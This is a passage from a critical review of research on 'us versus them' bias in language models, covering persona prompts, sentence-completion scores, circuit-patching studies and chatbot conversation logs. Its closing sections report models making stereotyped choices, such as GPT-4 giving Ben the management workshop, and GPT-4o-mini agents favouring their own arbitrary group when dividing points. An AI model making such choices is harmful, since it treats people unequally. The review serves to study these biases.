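Prama and colleagues addressed much of this problem in a follow-up test, in which they told each persona to aim its "They are" sentences at the opposing side. The average score rose by 9.1% for liberal personas and 7.7% for conservative ones, but conservative personas still scored 10.5% higher than liberal ones, so the ambiguity explains little of the difference between them. DeepSeek's scores rose most, by 24.2% for the liberal persona and 19.3% for the conservative one, while GPT-4.1's and LLaMA-3.1's rose by less than 5%.

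Another concern is that GPT-4.1 gave the maximum score of 100 to "We are advocates for evidence-based policymaking and scientific progress". The paper's illustrative scale gives 100 to a sentence that calls "us" the "pure and rightful rulers of this land". If GPT-4.1 scores ordinary political slogans this highly, any political persona will raise the average, even one that expresses no contempt for anyone.

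The models' use of the two pronouns also suggests that much of the change comes from talking about politics at all. The researchers represented each use of "we" and "they" as an embedding and measured the distance between the averages for each persona. For "they", the conservative and liberal averages were 0.58 and 0.59 from the average without a persona, but only 0.13 from each other. For "we", the corresponding distances were 0.46, 0.50 and 0.21.

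### Earlier persona tests with surveys

In *I Am Not Them*, Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024) tested personas by asking models to agree or disagree with statements instead of having them complete sentences. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama 2 eight statements about individualism and nine about collectivism, in six languages. They asked each question 100 times, and the models rated their agreement from 1 to 9.

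They then added a persona that valued individualism in English, French and German, or collectivism in Chinese, Korean and Japanese. They defined ingroup bias as the rise in agreement with the persona's own values, and outgroup bias as the fall in agreement with the opposite values. In ChatGPT the rise averaged 1.15 points and the fall 3.96, so they reported that outgroup bias was 3.45 times as large as ingroup bias. The ratio was 5.18 in Gemini and 1.84 in Llama 2.

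Most of this imbalance in ChatGPT may come from the scale. Without a persona, ChatGPT already agreed with both sets of values, with averages between about 6.7 and 8.1, so its answers could rise by at most about two points but fall by about six. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the reported averages, show each change as a percentage of the largest possible change.

| Language | Rise, own values | Fall, opposite values | Rise, % of maximum | Fall, % of maximum |
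|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.49 | 3.96 | 75% | 62% |
| French | 2.08 | 5.69 | 89% | 94% |
| German | 0.98 | 4.20 | 78% | 64% |
| Chinese | 1.03 | 3.51 | 71% | 53% |
| Korean | 0.43 | 3.32 | 46% | 51% |
| Japanese | 0.85 | 3.05 | 67% | 44% |

Measured this way, the rise is larger than the fall in four of the six languages. The persona also described someone who gives "extremely more importance" to one set of values, which is close to telling the model to reject the other. The study shows that these models followed a persona consistently in several languages, but it is poor evidence of hostility towards people, since rejecting collectivism is different from disliking collectivists.

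### Whose attitudes does a persona reveal?

GPT-4.1's average "they" score rises from 45.2 to 87.2 when a one-line instruction tells it to be a conservative, and to 68.6 when the instruction says to be a liberal. The model is the same each time, so the scores can't all measure one fixed attitude. They are more naturally read as GPT-4.1's portrayal of how such people talk. Prama and colleagues lean towards this view, suggesting that models learn the outlooks of social groups as well as facts about them, but they leave open what happens inside the model.

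But a model's own leanings may affect how it plays an assigned persona. Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Persona Setting Pitfall*, asked GPT-4o to rate six Republican and six Democratic statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), with and without a persona.

| Persona | Republican statements | Democratic statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.53 | 2.43 |
| Democrat | −2.54 | 2.84 |
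| Republican | 0.90 | −0.54 |

GPT-4o leaned towards the Democratic statements both without a persona and when told to answer as a "Human" or a political independent. As a Democrat it gave answers near the ends of the scale, but as a Republican it stayed much closer to the middle. The averages fit two explanations. The model's default leaning may have pulled its Republican answers towards the middle, or those answers may correctly reflect disagreement among Republicans about some of the statements, such as the claim that nobody can feel naturally homosexual.

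Results without a persona are the better guide to a model's default behaviour, because persona results mostly show what the model can be told to imitate. To check whether the imitation is accurate, researchers could collect "We are" and "They are" sentences from conservatives and liberals and mix them with the models' sentences. Readers who didn't know the source could then score all the sentences for hostility, which would show whether, for example, the models' conservatives are more hostile than real ones.

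## Which parts of the model produce the asymmetry?

If a few parts of a model produced the asymmetry, developers could alter only those. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* searched for such parts in the base models GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. It found a small set of internal connections that seem to strongly affect how happy the model's next word is. Disrupting them lowered the bias score by 3 to 36%, but it also badly damaged the models' language ability. These connections probably have little to do with the difference between "we" and "they".

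### Edges, and how to test one

A language model processes text in layers. GPT-2 Small has 12 and each Llama model has 32. Every layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and an MLP block, which transforms the information at each word separately. Each of these parts outputs a list of numbers, called its activation, that later parts can use. An edge is a link from one part to a later one. By the paper's count, GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges and each Llama model has 542,257.

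The direct way to test an edge is activation patching:

1. Run the model on a prompt and score its prediction.
2. Run it on an altered version of the prompt and save the activations.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace the numbers passing along one edge with the saved ones.

The change in the score is the effect of that edge. The study used 660 prompts, so testing every edge of one Llama model this way would take about 358 million runs.

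The researchers instead used a shortcut called edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. It estimates the effects of all the edges from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find out how a small change in each internal number would affect the result. These rates of change are the gradient. The estimate for an edge is:

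score = | gradient at the receiving part · (sender's activation on the original prompt − its activation on the altered prompt) |

Suppose the sending part outputs only two numbers, which are 2.0 and 1.0 on the original prompt and 1.5 and 1.2 on the altered one. The differences are 0.5 and −0.2. If the gradients are 0.4 and 0.1, the score is |0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−0.2)| = 0.18. An edge scores high if the alteration changes the values it carries and the prediction is sensitive to that change.

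The shortcut assumes that the effect grows linearly, which is often wrong. When Syed and colleagues compared estimated with measured effects in a small model, the estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice the measured size. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the change. It also introduces a check that flags unreliable scores, requires one more backward pass, and has been run on models as large as those studied here. The scores in *Localized, unstable, and entangled* have not been checked this way, though the paper acknowledges that the approximation may miss nonlinear effects.

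### What the study measured

Each prompt names one of 165 identities and then opens a sentence for the model to complete, as in "Consider yourself liberals. We are so". The other three openings are "People like us are so", "We tend to" and "We deserve". One altered version of the prompts replaces the identity with a placeholder, as in "Consider yourself abc. We are so". The other keeps the identity and changes the pronoun to "they" or "them".

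The prediction score, L1, is the total probability of happy words among the model's most likely next words minus that of unhappy ones, averaged over the prompts. A word counts as happy if its rating in the LabMT list is above 6 out of 9 and as unhappy if its rating is below 4.

Suppose a model completes "We are so" with "happy" at a probability of 0.20, "proud" at 0.10 and "afraid" at 0.08, and its other likely words are neutral. The prompt's score is the total for the positive words minus the total for the negative ones, or 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22. If the model completes "They are so" with "happy" at 0.12 and "afraid" at 0.10, that prompt scores 0.02. The asymmetry is the difference between the two scores, 0.20.

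L1, though, measures how happy the next word is after one kind of prompt, not the gap between two kinds. For their main experiments, the researchers chose the placeholder alteration, which keeps the pronoun the same in both runs. Their "ingroup" edges are therefore the ones through which a word like "liberals" affects the happiness of the next word after "we", and their "outgroup" edges do the same after "they". An edge that responds only to the pronoun could score zero even if it mattered a great deal to the asymmetry.

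The pronoun alteration would have tested the asymmetry more directly, because it makes the comparison the study is about. The researchers gave up that comparison and used the placeholder for a small gain in accuracy. The edges found with the placeholder usually reproduced the full model's L1 a little better, with an error of 0.168 instead of 0.181 for "we" prompts in GPT-2 Small.

### The next-word scores point the wrong way

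L1 is higher after "they" than after "we" in all four models. The paper also reports the probability of happy words separately, and subtracting L1 from that probability gives the probability of unhappy words.

| Model | L1, "we" / "they" | Happy words, "we" / "they" | Unhappy words, "we" / "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.277 / 0.293 | 0.392 / 0.385 | 0.115 / 0.092 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.250 / 0.289 | 0.330 / 0.353 | 0.080 / 0.064 |
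| Llama-2 7B | 0.175 / 0.246 | 0.255 / 0.306 | 0.080 / 0.060 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.233 / 0.267 | 0.316 / 0.343 | 0.083 / 0.076 |

Unhappy words were more likely after "we" in every model, and happy words were more likely after "they" in three of the four. Yet the paper calls the "they" results "outgroup negativity" and looks for the edges that produce it.

The paper doesn't explain how this fits with its 30-token continuations, which are happier after "we". The first word of a continuation may follow a different pattern from the rest, since people often write "We are so sorry" and "They are so cute". Part of the gap in the longer texts may also come from repeating "we", which LabMT counts as a happy word. Or someone may have swapped two labels in the table. Scoring the continuations again without their pronouns and publishing the next-word scores for each opening separately would narrow down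 the possible explanations.

The researchers also compared L1 with two established tests of stereotyping, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Both tests rank the four models in the reverse order of their L1 scores, for both "we" and "they" prompts. The researchers count this as agreement for "they", where a low L1 means more negative words. But comparing L1 levels across four models can't show that L1 captures the gap between the pronouns.

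So the edges described below influence the happiness of the next word. Nobody has shown that they produce the asymmetry.

### Important edges in the middle and late layers

The researchers counted how many of the 300 highest-scoring edges in each model start or end in each layer. Few start or end in the early layers.

| Model | Layers | Where the important edges are |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | From about layer 4, with a peak at 8–9 |
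| GPT-2 Large | 36 | From about layer 18, with a peak at 25 |
| Llama-2 7B | 32 | Mostly layers 16–23, with a peak at 20 |
| Llama-3 8B | 32 | Layers 14–23, and again at 28–31 |

The researchers suggest that the signal emerges only after the model has combined the prompt's words into a meaning. That is plausible, but it isn't true of every bias. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) used much the same method on prompts such as "Afghan people are so" and found the important edges in Llama-2 mainly in layers 0–11 and 30–31, almost the reverse of the pattern here.

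The researchers also tested how much of L1 a few edges can produce on their own. They kept the 30 highest-scoring edges, disabled all the others and measured L1 again. The result differed from the full model's L1 by 61 to 86% of the full model's value, depending on the model and the pronoun. Assuming that L1 fell, the 30 edges reproduced 14 to 39% of it. The researchers call this "a substantial portion". It would be impressive for 30 edges out of half a million, but it is less than half of the signal.

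Even these percentages may be too high, because L1 need not be zero when every edge is disabled. If disabling an edge means giving it the activation from the "abc" prompt, then disabling all of them produces the L1 of the "abc" prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) gives a standard definition of faithfulness that subtracts this starting score first. For illustration, suppose the "abc" prompts score 0.10 in GPT-2 Small. The 30 edges bring L1 to 0.109, so they would account for only 0.009 of the 0.177 difference between the two kinds of prompt, or 5%. The paper that reports the 30-edge result doesn't give the real starting score.

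### Do "we" and "they" use different edges?

The researchers listed the top 300 edges separately for "we" and "they" prompts. The two lists share 228 edges in GPT-2 Small but only 99 in Llama-3. They drew two random sets of 300 edges from each model 1,000 times to find out how much overlap to expect by chance.

| Model | Shared edges | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 76% | 0.93% |
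| GPT-2 Large | 69% | 0.04% |
| Llama-2 7B | 51% | 0.05% |
| Llama-3 8B | 33% | 0.05% |

The overlap is clearly too large to be a coincidence. The edge totals behind these figures count three inputs to each attention head in GPT-2 and one in Llama. With the Llama rule, GPT-2 Small has 11,467 edges and a chance overlap of 2.6%, which doesn't change the conclusion. The researchers conclude that the larger models handle the two pronouns through more separate pathways, but they warn against treating this as a general effect of size, since the four models also differ in design and training data.

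The random baseline can't support that conclusion, because it doesn't show how much two lists would differ if both came from "we" prompts. These rankings are unstable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that small changes in the input data or settings produced very different sets of edges. Chandna and colleagues found hardly any overlap between the edges for "Afghan people are so" and those for "As expected, Afghan people are so". If adding two words can change most of the list, an overlap of 33% between "we" and "they" may have little to do with the pronouns.

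A fixed list of 300 edges is also about 0.9% of all edges in GPT-2 Small but less than 0.06% of those in the Llama models, so the results aren't directly comparable across models. The researchers could address both problems by splitting the "we" prompts in half at random and comparing the lists from the two halves. If those lists shared 90% of their edges in Llama-3, the 33% would reflect a real difference.

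Overlap is a poor guide to what a set of edges does. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) describes the components GPT-2 is known to use to identify which of two people received something. Edge attribution patching found a set that contained at least 90% of those components but reproduced none of the behaviour.

### What further training does to the edges

The researchers repeated the search after two kinds of fine-tuning. One was ION, which Prama and colleagues designed to make models write neutral sentences. The other was training on the complete works of Shakespeare, which serve as a control because they are unrelated to the prompts.

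GPT-2 Small barely changed. It kept 98% of its important edges after ION, and 92% of its "we" edges and 88% of its "they" edges after Shakespeare. The larger models changed much more, and inconsistently. After Shakespeare, GPT-2 Large kept 10% of its "they" edges and Llama-2 kept 2% of its "we" edges, while Llama-3 kept about half of both types. After ION, Llama-3 kept none of its "we" edges.

Since training on Shakespeare rearranged the edges about as drastically as ION did, the changes after ION aren't evidence that it worked by rerouting the bias. The paper also doesn't give L1 before and after either kind of training, so readers can't compare the change in the edges with the change in behaviour.

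The researchers made a third list for each model from the "we" and "they" prompts together. In Llama-3, this combined list kept 84% of its edges after ION, which is hard to believe given that all of the top 300 "we" edges had dropped out of their own list. The "they" prompts could dominate the combined list, but it is at least as likely that the rankings are mostly noise.

### Patching the edges

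All the results so far rest on estimated effects. To test the edges directly, the researchers patched the top 1% at once, using activations from altered prompts, and measured the bias score again. For comparison, they patched the same number of randomly chosen edges that were also highly active.

| Model | Fall in bias score, top 1% of edges | Fall in bias score, random edges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.24% | 1.62% |
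| GPT-2 Large | 14.76% | 5.69% |
| Llama-2 7B | 26.41% | 6.27% |
| Llama-3 8B | 35.60% | 9.88% |

The top edges had two to four times the effect of the random ones. This is the best evidence in the paper that the method finds edges that matter to the score.

Removing the top 5% of edges cut the *attribution score* by at least 90% in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3, and by nearly as much in the other two models. The researchers take this to mean that a few edges account for most of the biased behaviour. But patching the top 5% lowered the *bias score* by only 5.66% in GPT-2 Small and 35.48% in Llama-3.

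The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. The attribution score is the sum of the edges' estimated importance, so removing the edges with the highest estimates necessarily reduces it. For example, if five of 100 edges score 18 each and the other 95 share 10 points, removing the five cuts the total from 100 to 10, whatever happens to the model's predictions. The drop in the attribution score shows that the edges' scores are very unequal.

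The effect on predictions can be much smaller than the attribution scores imply. The score ignores direction, so an edge that raises L1 by 5 points and one that lowers it by 5 add 10 to the total but cancel out when both are patched. The score also estimates each edge's effect in isolation, though other edges can make up for a missing one. Patching also can't remove whatever happiness the "abc" prompts share with the originals, which may be why the fall in Llama-3 was about the same with 10% of edges patched (35.43%) as with 1% (35.60%).

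### The damage to language ability

The researchers gave the patched models three tests. CoLA tests whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage, and WikiText-2 measures how well it predicts ordinary text. The WikiText-2 result is a perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

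| Model, top 1% of edges / random edges | Fall on CoLA | Fall on HellaSwag | Rise in WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 9% / 13% | 7% / 5% | 440 / 1,576,099 |
| GPT-2 Large | 12% / 16% | 24% / 29% | 2,020 / 1,536,265 |
| Llama-2 7B | 18% / 16% | 64% / 66% | 6,256 / 8,023 |
| Llama-3 8B | 21% / 19% | 54% / 50% | 101,349 / 303,301 |

A model that guessed blindly among the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 50,257. The random patches raised both GPT-2 models' perplexity far above that. Patching the top edges in Llama-3, whose vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, brought it close to blind guessing. The researchers point out that a model in that state may have a lower bias score simply because it no longer predicts sensible words.

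They conclude that the bias is "functionally entangled" with general language ability. By their own criterion, patching the top edges should then do more damage than patching random ones. But across the three tests and the three amounts of patching (1%, 5% and 10%), the top edges did more damage in only nine of 36 comparisons, and never on WikiText. The results show that patching thousands of edges at once wrecks a model, whichever edges they are, but not that the edges behind the bias are especially important to language.

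Some of the WikiText figures also look wrong. The rises in the three larger models are 24,092.63, 35,092.63 and 47,092.63 with 5% of the top edges patched, and all three end in 0,336.20 with 10% patched. Independent measurements would almost never agree to the last five digits, so these six numbers need checking.

### Could an edit remove the asymmetry?

The researchers don't offer patching as a remedy. It would require an altered copy of every prompt and would leave about two thirds of the bias score in place even in Llama-3, where it worked best. They suggest gentler methods, such as nudging a model's activations in a chosen direction or changing its training.

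Less damaging edits may be possible. Chandna and colleagues patched 3,000 edges in Llama-2, a little over half as many as the top 1% here. For prompts like "As expected, Afghan people are so", nationality bias fell by 35.4%, while performance on CoLA and on a test of recognizing names changed by only 0.01%. For the same prompts without "As expected", the bias fell by 9.16%. In GPT-2 Large, it rose by 8.89% without the phrase and fell by 71.3% with it.

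An edit that depends this much on wording would be of little use, since people can mention "us" and "them" in many ways. Wu and colleagues think the problem may be general. They found that GPT-2 Small relied on almost entirely separate sets of edges for different sentence patterns in the same grammatical task, so altering one set might not affect a sentence with another pattern.

A fair test of editing would choose the edges by swapping "we" for "they" in the prompts. It would then measure the gap in happiness between the two versions, rather than the happiness of each, and check the edited model on openings that weren't used to choose the edges. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* already includes the altered prompts needed to choose the edges.

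## Does the asymmetry appear in real conversations and in decisions?

In real English conversations, both chatbots and their users write more positively after "We are" than after "They are". There is less evidence on decisions. Models can treat groups unequally when they choose between people, but nobody has yet connected those choices to the sentence-completion scores.

### Sentences from 1.5 million conversations

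Hu and colleagues searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for sentences starting with "We are" or "They are". WildChat contains over half a million conversations with ChatGPT, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 different models. The researchers collected 25,395 sentences, about one for every 60 conversations, and scored them as in the main test.

For the models' sentences, the pooled odds ratios were 1.80 for solidarity and 1.57 for hostility. For the users' sentences they were 1.86 and 2.58. The preprint by Hu and colleagues gives the ratios for each collection, here with 95% confidence intervals:

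| Who wrote the sentences | Sentences | Solidarity | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in WildChat | 10,507 | 1.71 (1.56–1.87) | 1.40 (1.20–1.62) |
| Users in WildChat | 2,453 | 2.17 (1.82–2.59) | 2.20 (1.73–2.78) |
| Models in LMSYS | 10,247 | 1.92 (1.73–2.12) | 1.78 (1.50–2.10) |
| Users in LMSYS | 2,188 | 1.55 (1.27–1.89) | 3.08 (2.36–4.03) |

Users had clearly higher hostility ratios than models in both collections. Users also had higher solidarity ratios in WildChat, but models had higher ones in LMSYS, a difference that the nearly equal pooled figures don't show. The intervals are probably too narrow because the pooled regression accounts for which collection a sentence came from but not which conversation. A user who asks for ten chapters of one story can therefore contribute many related sentences that the regression treats as independent.

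Hu and colleagues count it in favour of their method that the ratios in conversation are similar to the overall level across the models they tested. But that overall level comes mostly from base models, and people normally talk to tuned ones. With the instruction prompt, the typical tuned model had a hostility ratio of only 1.0, so the chatbots in these conversations showed more hostility than tuned models typically did in the test.

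The researchers offer two possible reasons: chatbots may respond to bias in what users write, or the effect of tuning may weaken over a long conversation. They could test the first by checking whether a model's "they" sentences are more negative after the user has written a negative one, and the second by comparing first replies with later ones. The article reports neither comparison.

### Chinese users showed no gap

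Liu and colleagues found a different pattern in Chinese conversations from WildChat. ChatGPT's sentences showed significant solidarity and hostility, with odds ratios about twice those of users' sentences, which were close to 1. ChatGPT's sentences about "them" were also more toxic than those about "us", while users' sentences showed little difference.

The 4,079 "interactions" in the paper's data are single sentences, and users wrote only 493 of them. The replies all came from versions of ChatGPT, mostly GPT-3.5, so the analysis covers ChatGPT writing in Chinese, not the Chinese models in the main experiment. The researchers call the analysis exploratory.

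With so few user sentences, a gap could go undetected, though probably not one as large as in English. If the 493 sentences divide between "we" and "they" in the same proportion as the full set, about 303 to 190, and 12% of each are negative, the odds ratio is 1, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.57 to 1.75. That interval includes a true ratio of 1.5 but excludes the 2.20 found for WildChat's English users.

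Part of the difference may come from sentences about objects. An English user asking for help might write "They are not loading" about some pictures, which counts towards outgroup hostility. The Chinese analysis left out 它们, the word for "they" when it refers to things. This could explain why English users have such high hostility ratios, but not why Chinese users showed no solidarity.

The kind of request matters too. If a user writes "We are a small company that makes chairs" and asks for an advertisement, the user's sentence is neutral but the chatbot's "We are" sentences will be glowing. Many requests like this would produce an asymmetry in the chatbot's replies but not in users' messages. If English users more often paste in finished text, such as articles or essay drafts, their messages would show the asymmetry found in ordinary writing. Neither paper reports how common each kind of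 request was.

Stories raise a similar problem. If a user asks for a scene in a besieged city, a soldier's line such as "They are butchers" is counted as the chatbot's hostility. "We" in a reply may refer to the soldiers or the chair company, whereas a user's "we" is more likely to refer to a group the user belongs to. Reading a few hundred of these sentences with the messages before them would help explain much of the reversal.

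Neither study shows that reading such text changes users. Both count sentences, and Hu and colleagues leave users' reactions to future research, so their worry that models pass the bias back to people remains a hypothesis. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to chatbots with a large or small asymmetry and comparing their attitudes towards outgroups afterwards.

### Short tests and realistic tasks

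A model's score on a short test may also be a poor predictor of its behaviour in longer tasks. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) examined this for stereotypes about gender and occupation in seven instruction-tuned models: three sizes of Llama 2 chat and four of Google's Flan-PaLM.

In one of their short tests, the researchers gave a model an opening such as "accountant is" and compared the probabilities of male and female next words. In the other, they asked the model who "he" or "she" refers to in a sentence about, for example, a physician and a secretary. The realistic tasks were to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a certain job, a profile of an imaginary user of a product, and a short text for people learning English. The researchers covered 40 occupations and generated 30 or 64 texts per task and occupation, depending on the model.

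They used three measures of bias. Suppose 27 of a model's 30 stories about accountants have a male main character, and 3 of its 30 stories about nurses do. The male share minus the female share is then 0.8 for accountants and −0.8 for nurses.

- Neutrality ignores the sign, so its average here is 0.8.
- Skew keeps the sign, so its average is 0, because the model doesn't favour men or women overall.
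- The stereotype measure compares how often the model follows the usual stereotype with how often it goes against it. If accountants are mostly men and nurses mostly women, it is 0.8.

In the short tests, the 13B model was the least biased of the three Llama models on all three measures. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of measure and task, fewer than the three expected on average from picking a model at random.

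This is a reason to be cautious about the prompts "We are" and "They are", which are as short and free of context as "accountant is". But a comparison of three or four models per family can easily miss a moderate relationship. The realistic tasks also gave conflicting results, so no single short test could have predicted them all. Lum and colleagues measured what models write in longer texts and did not test their decisions.

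### Biased choices from models that pass bias tests

A good score on a bias test can also be falsely reassuring. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) first gave GPT-4 a standard set of questions that invite stereotyped guesses. When a question didn't contain enough information to answer, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. They then tested GPT-4 and seven other tuned models less directly, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

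The association test adapts a psychological test that times how quickly people pair groups with good and bad words. The model gets a list of words and writes one of two group labels beside each. In one example, GPT-4 had to label seven humanities words and seven science words "girl" or "boy". It labeled five of the humanities words "girl" and five of the science words "boy". The score adds the share of words in each subject group that match the stereotype and subtracts 1, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43 here. Zero means no bias and 1 means a perfect match with the stereotype.

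In the decision test, the model chooses between two people. In one version, it writes short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then recommends one of them to lead a workshop on weddings and the other to lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop. When Bai and colleagues averaged results over the eight models, they found bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes in each test, although the decisions were less biased than the associations.

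To see whether the results of the two tests were connected, the researchers had GPT-4 do both in a single prompt. The odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high at a score of 1 on the association test as at a score of 0. If the chance was 50% at a score of 0, it would be about 73% at a score of 1. Putting both tests in one prompt may have created some of this link, since a model that has just paired Julia with weddings may make a decision consistent with that pairing. The researchers also wrote the decisions to match the associations, which makes a link easier to find than in ordinary use.

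GPT-4 was much less biased when asked to answer yes or no about one person at a time. It approved of women studying science in 91% of cases and humanities in 100%. A model that screens job applicants one by one could therefore behave differently from one that ranks them against each other.

These results are compatible with those of Lum and colleagues, who asked whether a short test can identify which model is least biased. The link in GPT-4 is between answers from a single model. Across the eight models, larger ones tended to have stronger associations but not more biased decisions, so association scores would be a poor way to rank models by how biased their decisions are.

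All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones often reason at length before answering. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that this reasoning reduces some implicit biases but not all.

### Dividing points between "us" and "them"

A preference for one's own group, whatever that group is, differs from stereotypes about women or older people. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this preference directly in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* by adapting the minimal group experiments for language models. They created 64 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, told each one that it was a pupil at a boarding school, and then split them at random into two equal groups.

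Each agent divided points between two other pupils by choosing one of 13 columns in a payoff table. It received no points itself and was told only which group each pupil belonged to. In one table, column 1 gives 18 points to the first pupil and 6 to the second, column 7 gives 12 to each, and later columns favour the second pupil. When the pupils came from different groups, the first was always from the agent's own group, so choosing a low-numbered column favoured that group.

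The other two tables change the price of favouritism. In the "double-penalty" table, the outgroup pupil usually loses about twice as much as the ingroup pupil gains, and in the "half-penalty" table about half as much. In a second version of the experiment, all 64 agents formed one group and the researchers told them that everyone in the other group was human. The figures are the average columns chosen:

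| Payoff table | Both pupils from own group | One from each group, all agents | One from each group, outgroup human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-penalty | 6.78 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Equal-penalty | 6.84 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half-penalty | 6.78 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

The first column of figures comes from the all-agent version. Agents chose near the middle when both pupils were from the same group, and favoured their own group when the pupils were from different groups. One agent picked column 1 of the half-penalty table, which gave the pupil from its own group 19 points and took 14 from the other pupil. The agent's explanation was "I want to support my own group member the most".

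The equal-penalty table is the cleanest evidence, because the two payoffs add up to 24 in every column but the last. In the half-penalty table, column 1 gives the pupils 5 points in total while column 7 takes 4 away, so some agents may have wanted more points overall and used group membership to decide who got them.

The favouritism disappeared when the other group was human. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a norm about treating humans well that the model learned in training. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. GPT-4o-mini may also have inferred what the researchers were looking for, since its training data probably includes descriptions of the famous minimal group experiments. The instructions also tell each agent that its own outcome depends on how others allocate points, which an agent could take as a hint that group members should look after each other.

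The 64 agents are all copies of GPT-4o-mini with different names, interests and personalities. So the experiment shows that this model can favour an arbitrary ingroup in this game, but not how common such behaviour is among language models.

A model can treat groups unequally even when it belongs to none of them. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models assign tasks to members of invented groups that didn't differ in any relevant way. The models sorted the groups into different tasks more sharply than human participants did, and the effect was stronger in newer and larger models. In people, this kind of bias can arise when someone relies on a few early results and stops trying alternatives. Rewarding the models for exploring reduced their bias. It is not obvious how a test of how a model completes "We are"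 could detect a bias that forms during a task.

None of these papers measured both sentence-completion scores and decisions in the same models, but some models appear in more than one study. GPT-4 and the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 chat had hostility ratios of 1.00 or less with the instruction prompt, yet all three showed the bias about careers in the test with Julia and Ben. A model can therefore show no outgroup hostility in its completions and still make stereotyped choices. Finding out whether models with higher hostility ratios make more biased choices would require giving both tests to a few dozen models with a wide range of ratios.
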